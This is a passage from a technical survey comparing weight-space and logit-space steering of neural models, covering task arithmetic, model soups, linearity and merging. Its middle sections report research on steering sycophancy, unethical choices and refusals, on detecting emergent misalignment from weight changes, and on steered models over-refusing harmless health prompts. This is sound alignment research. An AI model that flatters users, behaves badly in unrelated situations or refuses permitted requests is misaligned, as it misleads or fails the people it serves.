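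Two models trained from different random weights need not arrange their units in the same way. Two fine-tunings of one model start with the same arrangement, and if they move the weights only a little, each unit should keep roughly its original role. Subtracting their weights then compares units with similar roles. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved DistilGPT-2's weights far less than the distance between the two separately trained models. Distance is not the whole explanation, though, since the two networks in the table have weights that are far apart but compute the same function.

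Later work has made separately trained models easier to combine. Li and Shen transform the weights of both models so that they line up, without changing either model's outputs, and then interpolate between them. They measure the loss barrier, which is how far the loss along the path rises above a straight line between the losses at its ends. The barrier was close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small for models with billions. Ito and colleagues look for orderings of neurons that keep two networks from interfering with each other, and used them to merge small image classifiers trained on different data. These results suggest that the 2022 failure was at least partly due to misaligned weights. But they only test merging, and subtracting one model from another to extrapolate may require closer alignment.

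### Task arithmetic

The term "task vector" comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They add task vectors to give a model several skills, and subtract them to remove one. Subtracting is the weight-space counterpart of steering with an anti-expert alone:

$$\theta_0 - \lambda\tau^- = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_0 - \theta^-)$$

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" makes GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights. A classifier checked 1,000 generated texts for toxicity. Perplexity here measures how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles, so it is not comparable with the perplexity of generated text in the DExperts experiments.

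| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 and did little harm to the model's predictions. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Subtraction's advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain, because it is based on 8 toxic texts for subtraction and 18 for fine-tuning.

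The fourth row shows the result of training the model to increase its loss on toxic comments. Loss has no upper limit, and this training wrecked the model. A task vector comes from training that lowers the loss instead. The loss levels off as it falls, which is probably why reversing the vector is safer.

Ilharco and colleagues used differences of task vectors for analogies, though they did not subtract a toxic task vector from a non-toxic one. In one analogy, they built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews using labels only from Amazon reviews. They started with the task vector for Amazon sentiment, added one from training on Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on Amazon text. With a small T5 model, this raised accuracy from 88.6 to 89.9 percent, about halfway to the 91.1 percent they got by training on labelled Yelp reviews.

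They also warn that a high learning rate harms combinations of task vectors more than it harms the individual fine-tuned models. In all their experiments, they combined models fine-tuned from the same starting point.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account of what a task vector contains in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. If fine-tuning consists of a single step computed on the whole training set, with learning rate η, the task vector is $-\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Writing $L^+$ and $L^-$ for the losses on the desired and undesired texts, the steering formula becomes

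$$\theta_0 + \alpha(\tau^+ - \tau^-) = \theta_0 - \alpha\eta\,\nabla\big(L^+ - L^-\big)(\theta_0)$$

This is one training step that makes the desired texts more probable relative to the undesired ones, and α rescales the learning rate. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the equation holds only approximately. Zhou and colleagues, who tested image classifiers but not language models, found that the gradients of the first five passes through the data pointed in much the same direction as the gradient of the first pass.

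### Contrastive weight steering

In 2025, two groups applied the difference between two fine-tuned models' weights to modern language models. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used it to adjust writing style. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger used it to steer traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and called the method contrastive weight steering.

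Fierro and Roger made the two opposed models as follows:

1. They asked a model simple questions, with an instruction to show the trait, and collected the answers.
2. They asked again with an instruction to show the opposite trait.
3. They removed the instructions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra numbers that can afterwards be merged into the weights.
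4. They subtracted one model's weights from the other's and added a multiple of the difference to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

Because the instructions are absent during fine-tuning, each copy has to absorb the trait into its weights.

Fierro and Roger mainly compared weight steering with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the network's hidden states while it runs. The vector usually comes from the average difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of texts. They tested both methods on questions unlike those in the training data.

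- **Sycophancy.** Weight steering changed what the model answered, whereas activation steering was weak and mostly changed the tone.
- **Learned agreement.** They trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested it on problems in which the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering was again better at countering the habit of agreeing.
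- **Unethical choices.** When the model answered multiple-choice questions directly, an "evil" direction in the weights carried over better than one in the activations. When it reasoned first, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. The results also depended heavily on the format of the question.
- **Refusals.** A model trained never to refuse school mathematics problems met harmful requests phrased as such problems. Weight steering restored refusals and activation steering on the same data did not. Simply mixing examples of refusal into the training also worked surprisingly well.

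The two methods can differ partly because they act on different parts of the computation. Each block of a transformer adds a correction, $F(x)$, to its input, $x$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that changing the block's weights alters only $F(x)$, whereas steering after the block acts on the whole sum, $x + F(x)$.

The difference vector can also help monitor training. Some narrow kinds of fine-tuning make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured the angle between the change in weights from a fine-tuning run and their "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, they could use the angle to identify the runs on datasets known to have this effect, without having to find a prompt that exposed the behaviour.

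They note that the tasks were simple and controlled, that they tried only one kind of activation steering, and that they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They add that the method may remove only the kinds of misbehaviour that people can recognise well enough to write examples of. But they did little to optimise weight steering, so it may be able to do better.

An informal trial that a reader posted under the article was less favourable. The reader tried to reduce how much authority counts in a model's moral judgements. On a combined score, weight steering beat a carefully written prompt and five kinds of activation steering, but lost to eight others. The reader had run weight steering at a weaker setting than intended.

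Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, measured side effects more closely. They trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 4B to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that the steered model refused in two categories, crime and health advice that the model is not qualified to give.

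| α | Crime, harmful | Crime, harmless | Health, harmful | Health, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 83.6 | 2.2 | 47.2 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 96.0 | 7.8 | 89.0 | 40.2 |
| 2.0 | 99.2 | 42.0 | 99.0 | 89.2 |

For crime, α = 1.5 works well. With activation steering, the model refused 90.2 percent of the harmful requests but also 68 percent of the harmless ones. For health, no setting in the table makes the model refuse most harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones. Both copies were trained only on harmful prompts, so the difference between them probably encodes refusal in general as well as refusal of harmful requests.

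Kasliwal and colleagues call the jump in refusals of harmless health prompts, from 4.2 to 40.2 percent, a cliff. It looks steep partly because of the percentage scale. From α = 0.5 upward, successive steps multiplied the odds of refusal by about 7, 15 and 12, so the change had already begun while the percentages were still small.

The copy trained to refuse did much worse on its own, refusing 57 percent of harmless prompts in the crime test and 83.4 percent in the health test. This comparison does not show how much subtracting the other copy helped, because Kasliwal and colleagues did not try scaling down the refusing copy's task vector.

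Their own method fine-tunes only the weights that most affect whether the model refuses, which are less than 5 percent of the total. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared it with weight steering that could change every weight in the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. In the crime test, the restriction reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4 to 2.6 percent and barely changed refusals of harmful ones, which went from 86.0 to 83.6 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, and in a few of the health and legal tests the restriction did not improve the results.

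## When should the two give the same result?

Adding weights and adding logits give the same text when the logits are a linear function of all the weights that fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning a whole language model never meets this condition exactly, but it can come close if the weights change only a little and the steering strength α is modest.

### Cases of exact equality

The last step of a language model usually multiplies a list of numbers, the final hidden state $h$, by an output matrix $W$. Suppose the base model, the expert and the anti-expert are identical except for this matrix. They then compute the same $h$ from the same context, so

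$$W_0 h + \alpha\,(W^+ h - W^- h) = \big(W_0 + \alpha\,(W^+ - W^-)\big)\,h$$

The left side, which combines logits, equals the right side, which combines weights, for every α. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out this case.

GPT-2 and many other language models don't satisfy the condition even if only the output matrix changes. They also use that matrix to turn input tokens into numbers, so changing it changes $h$ too. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) also warns programmers to watch for shared matrices when writing code that averages weights.

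The equality extends to any model that is linear in all the changed weights together, but being linear in each one separately is not enough. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, which are both 1 in the base model, 1.1 in the expert and 0.9 in the anti-expert. At α = 1, combining outputs gives 1 + 1.21 − 0.81 = 1.40. Combining weights makes each weight 1.2, so the output is 1.44. If only one of the two weights had changed, both methods would give 1.2. Successive layers of a network multiply in much the same way, so fine-tuning two of them is enough to make the two results differ.

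The two methods also give exactly the same result for any network, however nonlinear, when the anti-expert is the base model and α = 1. The base model then cancels out of both sums, leaving the expert. At α = 0, both methods give the base model.

The two methods can produce the same text even if their logits differ by a constant, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. This constant can vary from one context to the next.

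### Where the two begin to differ

For weights near θ0, we can approximate the logits with a Taylor expansion. Let $f(\theta)$ be the logits that a network with weights θ computes in some context, and write the two task vectors as $d^+ = \theta^+ - \theta_0$ and $d^- = \theta^- - \theta_0$. For a small change in weights, $u$,

$$f(\theta_0 + u) \approx f(\theta_0) + J[u] + \tfrac12 H[u,u]$$

$J[u]$ is the change in the logits if they kept changing at their initial rate. $H$ is the second derivative, and $H[u,u]$ measures how much that rate changes along the way. With $d = d^+ - d^-$, combining outputs gives

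$$f(\theta_0) + \alpha J[d] + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(H[d^+,d^+] - H[d^-,d^-]\big)$$

and combining weights gives

$$f(\theta_0) + \alpha J[d] + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} H[d,d]$$

The first-order terms are identical. The weight result minus the output result is therefore

$$\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} H[d,d] - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(H[d^+,d^+] - H[d^-,d^-]\big)$$

Halving both task vectors halves the first-order effect but divides this gap by four, so lighter fine-tuning brings the methods closer together. Increasing α moves them further apart, because the first term of the gap grows with α². Weight-space combination moves the network α times as far along $d$, where its response may be quite different. Output-space combination runs only the three original models and multiplies the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits by α.

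A model with one weight and one output, $f(\theta) = \theta + \theta^2$, shows the sizes involved. The base weight is 0.

| Expert and anti-expert weights | α | Combining outputs | Combining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 3 | 0.0600 | 0.0636 |

With the larger changes, combining weights gives a result 20 percent higher than combining outputs at α = 1 and 60 percent higher at α = 3. With changes a tenth as large, the differences are 2 and 6 percent. If the output were the log-odds between two tokens, the gap of 0.36 in the second row would multiply the odds by 1.43.

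In this example the expert and the anti-expert move in opposite directions. Two models trained on film reviews also share a change, toward the style of film reviews. Writing $m = \tfrac12(d^+ + d^-)$ for the average of the two task vectors, the gap becomes

$$\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} H[d,d] - \alpha H[d,m]$$

The second term appears because output-space combination measures the effect of sentiment in two models that already write like film reviewers, whereas weight-space combination applies the change in sentiment to a model that doesn't write that way. If the reviewing style affects how strongly the logits respond to sentiment, the two methods give different results.

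Lowering α doesn't remove this part of the disagreement. If the expert's weight is 0.3 and the anti-expert's is 0.1, the two have moved up by an average of 0.2.

| α | Combining outputs | Combining weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0204 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Even at α = 0.1, the weight result is 27 percent lower than the output result, because the shared term shrinks no faster than the steering effect. The match at α = 2 is a coincidence of this curve. A real model has tens of thousands of logits in each context, and the two results would not match at the same α for all of them.

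The formula for the gap is simpler when the base model replaces one of the fine-tuned models. If it replaces the anti-expert, the gap is $\tfrac{\alpha(\alpha-1)}{2}H[d^+,d^+]$, which is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, as expected. If it replaces the expert, the gap is $\tfrac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{2}H[d^-,d^-]$. At α = 2, the factor multiplying $H$ is 1 in the first formula and 3 in the second. If the two directions are equally curved, the methods should therefore diverge at a smaller α when steering uses only an anti-expert. All of these formulas omit third-order and higher terms, which can dominate when the weights move far.

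Rofin and colleagues also explained the similarity of the two methods by linearity, but the linearity of a different quantity. They assumed that an attribute score, such as the probability that generated text is positive, is linear in the weights near θ0. Adding $\alpha d^+ + \beta d^-$ to the weights then changes the score by $\alpha C^+ + \beta C^-$, where $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the score's slopes toward the expert and the anti-expert. They note that steering still works if the slopes vary, as long as $C^+$ stays positive and $C^-$ stays negative.

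This could explain why text becomes steadily more positive as α increases, but not why two methods would produce the same text. One model might give "good" and "great" probabilities of 0.3 each, while another gives "good" 0.6 and "great" 0. Both choose a positive word 60 percent of the time. The score also need not rise linearly with α when the logits do. If each unit of α multiplies the odds of a positive word by 9, starting from even odds, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.988, so the score levels off.

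### The loss gap between averaged weights and averaged logits

The most detailed analysis of the difference is about averaging. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same image model many times with different settings. They then compared a "model soup", which averages the resulting models' weights, with an ensemble, which averages their logits.

For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, let $t$ be the share of model B in the mixture and let $\delta = \theta_B - \theta_A$. The ensemble's logits minus the soup's are exactly

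$$\int_0^1 w_t(s)\, H_s[\delta,\delta]\, ds, \qquad w_t(s) = \min\{(1-t)s,\; t(1-s)\}$$

Here $H_s$ is the second derivative at a fraction $s$ of the way from A to B. The weighting $w_t$ is zero at both models and highest at the mixture, so curvature near the mixture matters most. The area under $w_t$ is $t(1-t)/2$, so if the curvature is constant along the line, the integral is $\frac{t(1-t)}{2}H[\delta,\delta]$.

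Wortsman and colleagues turn the gap in logits into a gap in loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Their approximation is

$$L_{\text{soup}} - L_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{t(1-t)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{soup}}}{dt^2} + \kappa^2\, \mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{Y}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right)$$

The parts are as follows.

- The factor $t(1-t)/2$ is zero at either model, where there is nothing to mix, and reaches its maximum of 1/8 halfway between them.
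- The second derivative of the soup's loss is positive if the loss forms a basin between the models. With its minus sign, this term then favours the soup.
- The variance term always favours the ensemble. $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' logits for answer $Y$ on input $x$, and the variance is over answers drawn from the soup's own distribution. It is small if the models' logits are similar or if the soup is nearly certain of one answer.
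- The constant κ multiplies all the logits before the loss is computed. Wortsman and colleagues chose it to make the soup's stated confidence match its accuracy as closely as possible.

The two terms in the bracket overlap. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss contains the variance plus a part that comes from the curvature of the logits. Adding the variance back cancels the variance part and leaves only the part from the logits. Suppose the logits are exactly linear between the two models, and the log-odds between two equally likely answers differ by 2 from one model to the other. With κ = 1, the variance and the second derivative of the loss are both 1, so the predicted gap is zero and the two methods can agree exactly even though the loss is curved.

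The analysis covers only mixtures between two models. If we treat the logits as quadratic and extend the line beyond model B, the factor $t(1-t)/2$ goes from 1/8 at the midpoint to −1 at $t$ = 2 and −3 at $t$ = 3. Agreement between averaged weights and averaged logits is therefore weak evidence that the two methods agree when they extrapolate, as steering usually does.

To test the approximation, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify ImageNet photographs. They used learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, two levels of image distortion during training, and two random seeds. They formed 21 pairs from these models and the original, and evaluated 11 mixing values for each pair. When they excluded the highest learning rate, the predicted gap correlated strongly with the true gaps in loss and in error rate, and usually had the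 right sign. They did not expect the formula to be accurate at $10^{-4}$, because the weights had moved far from their starting point.

Learning rate also affected how closely the methods agreed. In one comparison, Wortsman and colleagues combined three models trained with different amounts of image distortion. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five sets of unusual images, such as sketches.

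| Learning rate | Test images | Averaged weights (%) | Averaged logits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | ImageNet | 80.24 | 80.19 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Unusual images | 47.97 | 46.33 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | ImageNet | 80.08 | 80.17 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Unusual images | 49.75 | 49.36 |

On ImageNet, the methods were almost equal at both learning rates. On the unusual images, the gap between them was 1.64 points at the higher rate and 0.39 at the lower. With random pairs from a wider search, soup and ensemble accuracy were again close at small learning rates, but the ensemble was clearly better at high ones.

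High learning rates may also explain the failures on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large 32 times with learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. Averaging all 32 sets of weights gave 50.2 percent accuracy at deciding whether one sentence implies another, about the same as guessing, while the best single model scored 82.7 percent. They suspected that the broad range of training settings caused the poor result. Adding a model to the average only when it improved the average's accuracy gave 84.8 percent. They did not average logits in these tests.

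Combining outputs and combining weights can give similar accuracy but different probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seed. Averaging the logits made the predicted probabilities match the actual accuracy better, but averaging the weights did not. This difference hardly matters for a classifier that reports only its top answer, but it would change the text from a language model, which samples from its probabilities.

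### Equal outputs from opposite weights

The Taylor expansion requires the three models' weights to be close. Like reordering hidden units, changing signs can move the weights far without changing the outputs. In an attention layer, a query matrix and a key matrix turn each hidden state into two lists of numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$. The product of a query and a key determines how much one position in the text draws on another. If we flip the sign of every entry in both matrices, each product stays the same because $(-q)\cdot(-k) = q\cdot k$, so the model's outputs do not change.

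Averaging the weights of the original model and its flipped copy makes the query and key matrices zero. Their products are then zero too, so the layer attends equally to all visible positions. A mixture with 25 percent of the flipped copy is also damaged, because the mixing halves both matrices and cuts their products to a quarter of their size. Averaging the logits has no effect, because the two models' logits are identical.

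Shi and colleagues tested this on two T5-Large models, one tuned to write relevant answers and the other to write factually correct ones. Combining their weights worked about as well as combining their logits. The researchers then flipped the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model, which didn't change its behaviour, and tried a range of mixtures again. This time, combining weights did noticeably worse.

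Light fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a flip, because every entry of both matrices would have to pass through zero and change sign. Still, we can't tell whether an expert's and an anti-expert's weights can be safely combined just by comparing their outputs.

### Does fine-tuning stay in the linear regime?

In the linear regime, a model's logits change nearly in proportion to the change in its weights, so both methods should give nearly the same result. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within it. They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on eight image-classification tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They then replaced each fine-tuned model with its first-order approximation,

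$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta_0 + \tau) = f(\theta_0) + J[\tau]$$

using the same task vector τ. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the replacement would have performed about as well as the fine-tuned model. It performed significantly worse on single tasks for every version of CLIP.

The published averages imply that on ViT-B/32, the smallest version, single-task accuracy is about 93 percent for the fine-tuned models and 70 percent for their first-order approximations. On ViT-L/14, the largest, the figures are about 96 and 84 percent. The largest model thus seems closer to linear, though its approximation is still about 12 points less accurate.

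Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained the first-order approximation itself, which they call fine-tuning in the tangent space. This makes the model linear in its weights, so combining weights gives exactly the same result as combining outputs for every α, as with the output matrix. They compared the approaches in two tests. In the first, they added the task vectors for all eight tasks to the original model. In the second, they subtracted one task vector to make the model forget that task, while keeping at least 95 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy.

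| Model | Eight tasks added, ViT-B/32 (%) | Eight tasks added, ViT-L/14 (%) | Forgotten task, ViT-B/32 (%) | Forgotten task, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, first-order part only | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

Keeping only the first-order part of ordinary fine-tuning made addition worse, so addition normally benefits from the nonlinear part. The same change improved forgetting, which suggests that the nonlinear part is harmful when the task vector is subtracted. Training in the tangent space was better than ordinary fine-tuning in every column.

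Task arithmetic works reasonably well without linearity, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute to weight disentanglement. A model has this property if each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from that vector's task. A vector learned from traffic signs would then not change how the model reads handwritten digits, and both vectors could be added without interference. For CLIP, they found that interference was low near the original weights and rose when the task vectors were scaled by more than 1.

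Weight disentanglement does not imply that the two methods will give the same result for DExperts. Its definition assumes that each task has separate inputs, while an expert and an anti-expert are meant to change the model's output in the same contexts. The definition also does not require the outputs on a task to change in proportion to α. The success of task arithmetic on unrelated tasks is therefore little evidence that steering with weights will match steering with logits.

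### Training models to be more linear

A model trained in the tangent space takes roughly twice the usual computation to train and to run, and it tends to do worse on individual tasks. Later work has tried to get most of the benefit from ordinary models.

Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, looked for a part of the network that stays closer to linear. When they fine-tuned only the attention layers of CLIP, the first-order approximation came closer to the fine-tuned model's accuracy than when they tuned all the weights. Adding eight of the resulting task vectors to ViT-B/32 gave 78.37 percent accuracy, compared with 76.26 percent for tangent-space training and 70.00 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On seven language tasks with Flan-T5-base, the same three methods averaged 85.3, 77.8 and 73.2 percent. It is a little surprising that the attention layers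 stay closer to linear, since queries and keys multiply each other, but changing fewer weights may keep the total change smaller.

That result depended on tuning the size of the combined task vector, as a later comparison shows. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called DELTA. They tested it by adding the task vectors either at full strength (α = 1), without tuning, or at the strength that worked best on validation data.

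| Fine-tuning method | Eight image tasks, α = 1 (%) | Eight image tasks, best α (%) | Six text tasks, α = 1 (%) | Six text tasks, best α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 42.0 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 22.5 | 78.2 | 51.6 | 76.7 |
| Tangent space | 77.4 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| DELTA | 88.3 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the image model, ViT-B/32, scored 48.4 percent and the text model, T5-base, scored 61.7 percent. With attention-only tuning, adding all eight task vectors at full strength left both models below these scores. A model tuned this way may be closer to linear over the distance of a single task vector, but evidently not over the distance covered by the sum of eight.

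DELTA trains two copies of the model at once. One copy, the teacher, learns in the tangent space. The other, the student, learns by ordinary fine-tuning while also imitating the teacher's last hidden layer. At each training step, DELTA scales both task vectors by the same random number between 0.5 and 1, so the student has to respond to scaling as a linear model would. DELTA also penalizes changes in either copy's outputs on a broad reference collection of images or text. Training takes three times as long as usual and uses twice the memory, but the finished student runs at normal speed.

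Sommariva and colleagues also measured the gap between combining outputs and combining weights. They averaged the last hidden layer's outputs across all the fine-tuned models and compared the result with the same layer's output in a single model with averaged weights. With DELTA, the difference was close to zero on the eight image tasks, far smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. Imitating the teacher contributed more to this than the penalty did. Agreement at the last hidden layer carries over to the final scores because only a linear layer follows. This is the most direct evidence that training can make the two methods agree, but it concerns averages of image classifiers rather than extrapolation with a language model.

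Keeping each task vector from disturbing other inputs contributed more than linearity to how well DELTA's models combined. When the task vectors were added, training with only the penalty gave accuracy closer to the full method's than training with only the teacher did. Fully linear models still did better at subtraction. Two methods from 2025, τJp and TAK, train in the tangent space with penalties on interference. They reduced accuracy on the forgotten task to 3.0 and 2.8 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for DELTA and 20.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

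A small trial by Sommariva and colleagues extended the approach to generated text. They used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3.2 1B to be more helpful and another to be more concise, then varied how much of the second task vector they added. A version of DELTA without the penalty traded helpfulness against length almost as well as tangent-space training, as measured by a reward model. It was slightly worse at predicting which of two responses people prefer.

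Another approach is to correct the combined weights after fine-tuning. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) introduces HeRD-Merging, which trains a merged model to imitate output-space combination. Its target is the same weighted combination as in multi-objective decoding, with the base model as the reference. The training covers only strengths from 0 to 1, so it leaves out the negative weight that DExperts gives its anti-expert. The merged weights start as the usual sum of task vectors. For each group of behaviours, the method adds a small correction matrix multiplied by the product of those behaviours' strengths. It then trains these matrices to reduce the KL divergence between the target distribution and the merged model's.

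The corrections can compensate for a second-order effect, in which one behaviour's task vector changes the effect of another's. They cannot correct curvature along a single task vector, because the product is zero when only one behaviour is active. Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with combinations of three behaviours: using analogies, writing in bullet points and using archaic language. With the corrections, the merged models showed the requested behaviours 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for an ordinary sum of task vectors. So at full strength, either the sum was already close to the output-space target or the remaining differences hardly affected these easily recognised styles.

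Kunda and colleagues also used the first-order term by itself. They calculated how each hidden state starts to change as the strength of a task vector increases from zero, averaged this over many prompts, and added the result to the hidden states of the original model. They proved that the error in each prompt's first-order approximation is at most proportional to the square of the strengths, with a constant that depends on the second derivatives.

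This steering produced the requested behaviours 42.6 percent of the time with ordinary task vectors and 46.4 percent with HeRD-Merging, compared with 30.3 percent for the best of five existing activation-steering methods. The merged weights produced them 78 to 80 percent of the time. Neglected curvature is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the steering acted on a single layer and used the same vector for every prompt, whereas merging changed the weights in every layer.

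## What happened when both were tried on the same models?

Several groups have combined the same trained models both ways, by logits and by weights. The two methods did about equally well in some tests. Combining logits did somewhat better in others, and in one test the merged model produced gibberish. If the second-order error explains the gap, the gap should widen as fine-tuning moves the weights further and as the coefficients grow, a prediction these tests can check.

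### Sentiment control on GPT-2

In the test closest to DExperts, Rofin and colleagues (2022) steered GPT-2 Large with their positive and negative film-review models, adding the difference between the two models' logits in one case and between their weights in the other. They found the two methods' curves for average positivity and perplexity "almost identical" for α between 0 and 1, as they would be if the models were linear.

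These conditions favoured agreement. Both curves have to start from the base model at α = 0, and the fine-tuning was very light. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. If Rofin and colleagues used it, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ moved no weight by much more than 0.001. They also tried learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ and kept the settings that best predicted unseen reviews, so they had not set out to keep the changes small.

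The reported agreement extends only to α = 1, while the DExperts experiments used 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. One part of the second-order gap is proportional to α², so it grows about tenfold between α = 1 and α = 3.2, while the steering effect roughly triples. If this part were 5 percent of the steering effect at α = 1, it would be 16 percent at α = 3.2, before counting any higher-order terms.

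The other part of the gap comes from the film-review style that the two models share, and it would show even at a small α. The match therefore suggests that this style did little to change the effect of sentiment, at least on average.

The two methods can have the same average positivity score and still produce different text. A neutral text counts as 0.5, so a model that writes only neutral sentences scores the same as one that alternates between positive and negative ones. Rofin and colleagues did not compare the two methods' next-token probabilities, and they steered only sentiment.

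### Alignment strength on Zephyr

On a larger model, Zephyr 7B, Liu, Guo and colleagues found that mixing weights worked, but with a "performance penalty" compared with mixing logits. They tried mixing weights because mixing logits with DeRa doubles the computation needed to generate text. They combined two public versions of the model, one from before DPO training and one from after it, and raised λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. GPT-4 graded each mixture's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in eight subject areas, on a scale from 1 to 10. They add that Alexandre Ramé and colleagues had found the same penalty in earlier work on combining weights.

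If curvature is the cause, the penalty should follow the second-order factor λ(λ − 1)/2, which is −0.125 at λ = 0.5, halfway between the models, and 1 at λ = 2, the far end of the range. The two versions should then differ about eight times as much at λ = 2 as at λ = 0.5.

MT-Bench is too noisy to detect small differences between the two sets of probabilities. The released Zephyr scored 7.37, and a version that Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained with twice the KL penalty scored 7.23. If grades for single answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, an average over 160 of them has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than that gap. Where the scores clearly differ, the answers must have differed noticeably.

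### Models trained for different rewards

The choice between combining logits and combining weights also arises when a user wants a blend of several qualities, such as helpfulness and humour. In 2023 Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, a method that trains one model for each reward, all from the same starting weights, and then averages the models' weights using coefficients that reflect how much the user cares about each reward. If the user's preferences change, the weights are averaged again without further training, and only one model has to generate text.

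There is also a mathematical argument for averaging weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Bone Soups* that Ramé and colleagues showed averaging can reach the best possible weights in certain cases, such as when the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights. In the simplest such case, each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best point, equally steeply in every direction. The best point for a weighted sum of the rewards is then the weighted average of their best points.

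Shi and colleagues instead combine the outputs of such models, using multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step they choose the token

$$\arg\max_v \sum_i w_i \log P_i(v \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $w_i$ is the user's weight for reward $i$ and $P_i$ is the model trained for it. The reference model that they all started from drops out because the weights sum to one. With weights of 1, α and −α on a base model, an expert and an anti-expert, this is DExperts without truncation and with the most probable token in place of a random sample.

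### A case that averaging cannot solve

Shi and colleagues proved that rewarded soups cannot always produce the best model for a given blend of rewards, because that model is not always an average of the single-reward models with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. Their counterexample for training with a KL penalty is small enough to check by hand.

There are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and three rewards. Each reward gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the other two. At β = 1, the best models for the three rewards have logits of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), respectively. The network has three hidden units, and each trained model uses a different one. In each model, the weight leading into that unit and the weight leading out of it are both 1, and their product is the logit of 1.

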